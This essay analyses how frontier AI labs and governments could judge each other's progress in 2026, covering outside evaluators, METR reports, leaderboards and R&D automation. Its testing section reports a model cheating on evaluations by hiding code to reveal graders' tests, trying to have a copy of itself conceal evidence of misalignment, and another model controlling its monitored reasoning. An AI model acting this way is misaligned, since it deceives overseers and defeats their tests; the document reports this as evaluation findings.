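On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It encouraged them to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC also reported that nobody had settled who would pay the evaluators, how much they could see or whom they would answer to. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous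 self-policing".

The accord extended the idea of outside evaluation beyond the two labs that had already promised it. But signing it revealed nothing about a company's models or how fast it was developing them, and a signatory could presumably comply by hiring an auditor who saw very little. How much rivals could learn depended on the arrangements each lab then made.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for the work, and that the two already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. A rival would have the same concern when deciding whether to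 trust a report that Anthropic had slowed down.

By mid-October Anthropic had also given employee-level access to six researchers from METR, which has less of that problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell welcomed the step but said that six people could not audit a frontier lab. He said they would have to read internal reviews, incident reports and training documents while designing their own tests, and would inevitably miss things. Anthropic had used banks as a comparison, but banks have much larger teams of resident examiners. Six people might still be enough to tell whether a lab had stopped its largest training run, which is a much narrower question than whether its models are safe.

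OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

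On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It agreed to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz thought the organisations were well chosen but the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

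Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what rivals might eventually learn. Six Apollo staff were to work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims about subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developers. The claims were that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests did not bring it out, that no model had attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

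These are reasonably strong terms for finding out whether a model is safe, but they don't require anyone to report how fast OpenAI is moving or whether it has stopped a training run. A four-month assessment beginning in mid-November would last until March 2027, so rivals could learn little from it in December. The timing might not matter much if the danger were years away, but the first full assessment could take up most of a six-month crunch time.

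METR was now working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which was close to the two rivals sharing an outside assessor. Such an assessor could confirm that both labs had slowed down without telling either what the other had built. The labs had not given METR that job, and it would need permission from both to do it.

### What METR revealed about Anthropic

The most informative disclosure to rivals came from a METR investigation that predated the embedded evaluators. Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal estimates of progress, and had let it interview researchers. METR's report, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

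Rivals could not easily have worked this out from Anthropic's releases. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same speed. He thinks that explanation is untenable once unreleased models are included. The report therefore gave rivals new information from outside the company, of the kind that helps them judge whether Anthropic's lead will grow.

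It wasn't precise enough for rivals to work out how long the lead was. METR estimated the speedup at about 1.3 to 3 times, so a year of work at Anthropic would produce between 16 months and three years of progress at the old pace. Rivals also couldn't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic had removed much of it, including an analysis of what might slow progress down.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals, saying that explaining what was driving the speedup would have revealed commercially sensitive information and could have given others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is the old worry about pooled insights, and he was probably right that a list of effective methods would have helped competitors more than the public. But the two aims are hard to combine, because the more a lab removes, the less its rivals can verify.

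The report may also have made a mutual slowdown less likely. Amodei had called for a slower pace while METR was still working on the report, and rivals then read that his own company was speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, evidence that a rival is unlikely to stop reduces trust, and with too little trust nobody stops. The report is weaker evidence that Anthropic wouldn't slow down than it looks, because most of the period METR examined came before Amodei's essay and he had never promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. A second measurement a few months later would be a better test. If it showed a slower pace, it would be the first outside evidence that a lab had acted on Amodei's call.

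### The United States and China

An agreement among American labs would leave out China, which only Amodei's third step covered. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI during trade talks, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents.

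*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on the agreement. The White House referred to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said another exchange would take place by November. China's State Council called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and said the exchange would take place in November. Neither statement contained a promise to slow down or to reveal what either country had built.

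On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the American position. He expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, but said they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) portrays him as wanting to manage the competition rather than suspend it. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

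Exchanging test methods could help even if neither country trusts the other. If both used similar tests, each could more easily understand a later claim that a model was dangerous. An alert would reveal less about the state of the race. The other government would learn that a model had failed a test, and perhaps what the model could do, but not how much further the developer had got or whether the developer was holding back.

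The channel was also far from ready. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thought the two countries might not be able to agree on much more than the modest results of the September summit. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up.

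In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to require companies to report serious incidents to them. The accord that American companies signed in September was voluntary, so Washington might have nothing to pass on if a company didn't report an incident.

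## 2026: what the labs knew about risk and about each other

Stein-Perlman predicted strategic clarity about the risk, the labs' positions and the value of a small lead. To act on it, labs would also have to recognise that the end was near. The evidence from 2026 bears on all four points, but much of it concerns what the public could see, and the labs may have known more.

### Who was ahead

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and the end of June 2026, and that the median model led for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

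A new leading model does not always mean a new leading company. According to ProPakistani, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which took first place in 2026, was the first Anthropic model to lead since 2024. Other companies' models led in between, and some may have replaced a model from the same company.

Claude Fable 5 scored 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, which is too close to establish who was ahead. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) gives a 90% confidence interval of about 155 to 161 for GPT-5.5 Pro, which had earlier scored 159. If both scores have independent errors of this size, there is about a 65% chance that Claude Fable 5 was really better. The best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so one point equals about three and a half weeks of progress, and the six-point interval almost five months.

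The Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, puts the labs in a different order. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reports that in March Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). By then Anthropic had not led the ECI for well over a year. Its 22-point lead over OpenAI in the Arena means that voters would prefer its model to OpenAI's only about 53% of the time.

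The gap between the United States and China is easier to see. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by less than four. Public scores therefore reveal wide gaps but are poor at ranking close rivals, the ones that race models often predict will cut corners on safety.

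These scores are for models that people outside the lab can use. Suppose Lab A and Lab B both improve by 15 ECI points a year, but Lab A releases each model one month after finishing it and Lab B waits five months. If their released models have the same score, Lab B is four months, or five points, ahead. A lab that holds its models back for safety tests will look further behind than it is, and its rivals may relax or race harder because they misjudge its position. In September, five days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had a much better model.

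Each lab knows what it is holding back but may know little about what its rivals are holding back. The rumours that led OpenAI to attempt the Navier–Stokes problem were wrong about what Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved. Anthropic has promised to delay when it has clear evidence of a significant lead, but that promise would be hard to apply based on rumours and a one-point difference in ECI.

### What tests revealed about danger

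Knowledge of the risk from cyberattacks improved a good deal. Few outsiders could check Anthropic's claim in April that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of security flaws. Epoch AI reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 high- or critical-severity flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Some of the increase may have come from organisations looking harder after the warning, but the increase is hard to explain without AI that is good at finding flaws.

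Testing whether a model could take over AI research or would work against its developers is harder. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR uses more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

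METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, because the estimate is far outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The second interval runs from less than two days to more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longer tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

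A rival could not tell from these results whether OpenAI was ahead. By METR's usual method, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos Preview, but if cheating counts as success, it was far ahead of both. If time horizons double every four months, the gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about a year and a half of progress.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was probably the best evidence available, but a long-term trend is least useful when the worry is that a model might suddenly depart from it.

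METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect and report overt cheating, it would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. But METR warned that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR thought testers could not rule out such concealment in an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

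Astra's safety results in September fit both explanations. It kept to its task better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was also better at controlling the reasoning that OpenAI monitors. OpenAI's safety problem would have looked smaller to a rival that saw only the first result than to one that saw both.

OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of its conclusions, but it also says the public should not rely on such an evaluation as robust formal oversight.

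Anthropic became less certain during the year about how much risk its own models posed. METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In its updated review (2026), METR noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic used. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks from autonomous AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

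Labs have a great deal of evidence that outsiders don't see. Anthropic disclosed in September that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor checks each action before an agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. Most of what the company knows about its agents therefore depends on how well other AI systems judge them.

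### How much of the research AI was doing

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic had promised in May to publish more about how much AI was speeding up its work. The company's research agenda also included the question of how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, to test the decisions of lab leaders, boards and governments. Staff at AI Impacts had discussed a similar exercise five years earlier.

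Anthropic published its first figures on 17 September, in a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, where AI is not involved in a task, to level 5, where it works without human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of the task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90% of the work, but had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

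To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents, mostly recording work in July. It grouped them into 542 categories of varying detail, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If Claude tends to exaggerate its own role, the 26% figure is too high, although a constant bias would not explain such a large rise. Anthropic thinks other labs could produce the same index with outside validation, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

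A lab can automate much of its work without speeding up by nearly as much. In August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but did not believe AI had doubled the pace of the work. Suppose the index measures shares of working time. If Claude instantly did the 26% of work it leads and nothing else changed, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. The overall speedup would then stay below two only if Claude made the roughly 64% of work on which it collaborates less than 1.6 times as fast. In reality, people still have to supervise the work Claude leads, and researchers may have to wait for computing power.

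METR's finding in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier does not contradict this. Some of that increase could have come from more staff and computing power, whereas Anthropic compared its pace in August with what it would have been without AI.

OpenAI released different figures in *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September. It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

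These figures measure how much AI labour OpenAI used, and an agent can work for a day without achieving anything. The agents' results were more modest. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning accounted for very little of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue. Experiments per researcher reached a record, but available computing power had also grown. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its individual measures.

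A rival would struggle to compare the two labs from these disclosures, because 26% of the work and 3.1 workdays of AI labour measure different things. But OpenAI also sorted its research tasks using a scheme from Epoch AI. If both labs used the same categories and levels, and an outside assessor checked the results, the labs could learn which was closer to automating its research without revealing their methods.

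Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work. For research that AI did itself, the share was about 12%. Cotra had asked labs to disclose this sort of figure, which gives some evidence of how careful they are. But Anthropic pointed out that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not show how much effort the company puts into safety overall.

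OpenAI's post shows how hard it can be to judge whether a rival has slowed down. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the computing power used for one category of training experiments with Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in a week. But the computing power used for such experiments with other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. A rival told truthfully that OpenAI had cut its work on Astra by more than half could easily have greatly overestimated the slowdown.

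### Disagreement about how near the end was

OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that fully improves itself. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company published its figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. People at a frontier lab could therefore agree that the danger was close while their company kept its target date for building the system that worried them.

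Forecasts of AI progress differed by decades. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that the length of the tasks AI could do, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, AI that can do a 16-hour task could do a year-long one (about 2,000 hours of work) within roughly two and a half years. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

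Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Cotra's crunch time begins when AI can automate most AI research, which could happen long before AI is that good at law or management. In May, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028, which is closer to the event that matters for labs.

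Forecasters also disagree when they answer the same narrower question. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would become three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. A lab that shares Clark's view should save its lead for the next two years. One that expects two more decades could reasonably use a lead on safety now, since it will probably have others.

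### Whether a small lead would be decisive

A small lead could become decisive if better AI sped up AI research, which in turn produced better AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

The calculation starts with algorithmic efficiency, measured by how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given level of capability. In recent years, labs have roughly tripled this efficiency every year while tripling their research effort. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's ECI score. To sustain that pace without more people or chips, those seven points must triple effective research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

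Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual increase is lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, partly because research depends on more than staff labour.

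The average covers 18 months, so it could still miss a recent change. If the first eight points had made staff only 20% more productive, and the last eight accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, each of the later points would have raised productivity by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

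If progress becomes self-sustaining, companies with slightly better technology could end up with far more capable models than their rivals. Small leads would then matter much more than they did when the top place changed every seven weeks. Until progress is self-sustaining, a leader that stops adding staff and chips slows down as improvements become harder to find, which gives others a chance to catch up.

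Even above the threshold, the acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. Cutting the second step to 5 units makes training about 1.8 times as efficient, but eliminating it would only double efficiency. The leader would pull ahead for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think it very likely that AI will help much more with some parts of training than others. During a spurt, neither the leader nor its rivals could easily tell whether the lead would become permanent.

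AI might also advance rapidly only in areas where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. A lab could then appear far ahead of its rivals without having comparable economic or political power. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow progress more likely in the near term than acceleration in all areas.

Labs could reduce this uncertainty with information that only they have. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research budgets that labs spend on running AI for research. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so the share started at 1% or less, but it could now be anything up to 100%. Like Cotra, Cunningham and colleagues would like labs to run controlled trials, in this case to measure how much a better model raises productivity. Without such a trial,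 a lab may not know how much advantage its own lead gives it.

### Whether new capabilities were predictable

One of the two reasons for doubting that clarity would ever come was that new capabilities might keep appearing unpredictably. A good example is ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems have to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. People can solve all of the environments. In March 2026 the best AI model scored 0.5%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

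It is not clear that anyone forecast such a rise. The March scores were little help, because a model that fails almost every task might be close to solving them or years away. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Astra's ability was open to interpretation even after the results were in, because on the same day it scored 99.9% when it used software with features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage long tasks.

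A model's score on one test can jump suddenly even when its ability improves steadily. If the odds of solving a task (successes divided by failures) grow by a factor of about 2.6 every month, a model that starts at 0.5% reaches only 8% after three months but 63% after six. The odds grow at a constant rate throughout, but most of the rise in the score comes in the last three months. The ECI, which averages over many tests, has risen much more smoothly than scores on ARC-AGI-3.

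This regularity lets a lab roughly predict its next model's average score, but the danger depends on particular abilities, such as breaking into a well-protected operating system. OpenAI recognised Astra's possible danger only after building the model, less than four weeks before release began.

### Whether progress depended on new insights

The other reason for doubt was that progress might depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates suggesting that algorithms have improved fairly steadily. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700 in seven years, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Such steady improvement looks more like the result of many small advances than of a few great insights, although a great insight could still come.

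Several considerations make it less likely that a small, unknown team will suddenly overtake the leading labs. Research by Hans Gundlach and others, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that many improvements in algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. A team that discovered such an improvement would still need a great deal of computing power to benefit from it, and large computing projects are hard to hide. Others argue that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, which also costs money to produce. Since 2024, no lab has had a secret that kept it publicly ahead on the ECI for more than a few months.

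Outsiders do not know how much progress comes from better methods. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves across the whole training process range from 3.5 to 10 times a year, and there is little reliable data on the computing power that went into models after 2024. Two years of better methods would help a lab as much as about 12 times the computing power at the lower rate, or 100 times at the higher rate. If the higher figure is right, counting a rival's chips reveals much less about its position.

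Cunningham and colleagues think AI could be good at refining existing methods but less good at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently from a few examples in a new setting. They also suggest that AI pursuing better benchmark scores might stumble on one. A lab that found such a breakthrough would already have the computing power to use it, and its rivals might not learn of it until the lab released the resulting model.
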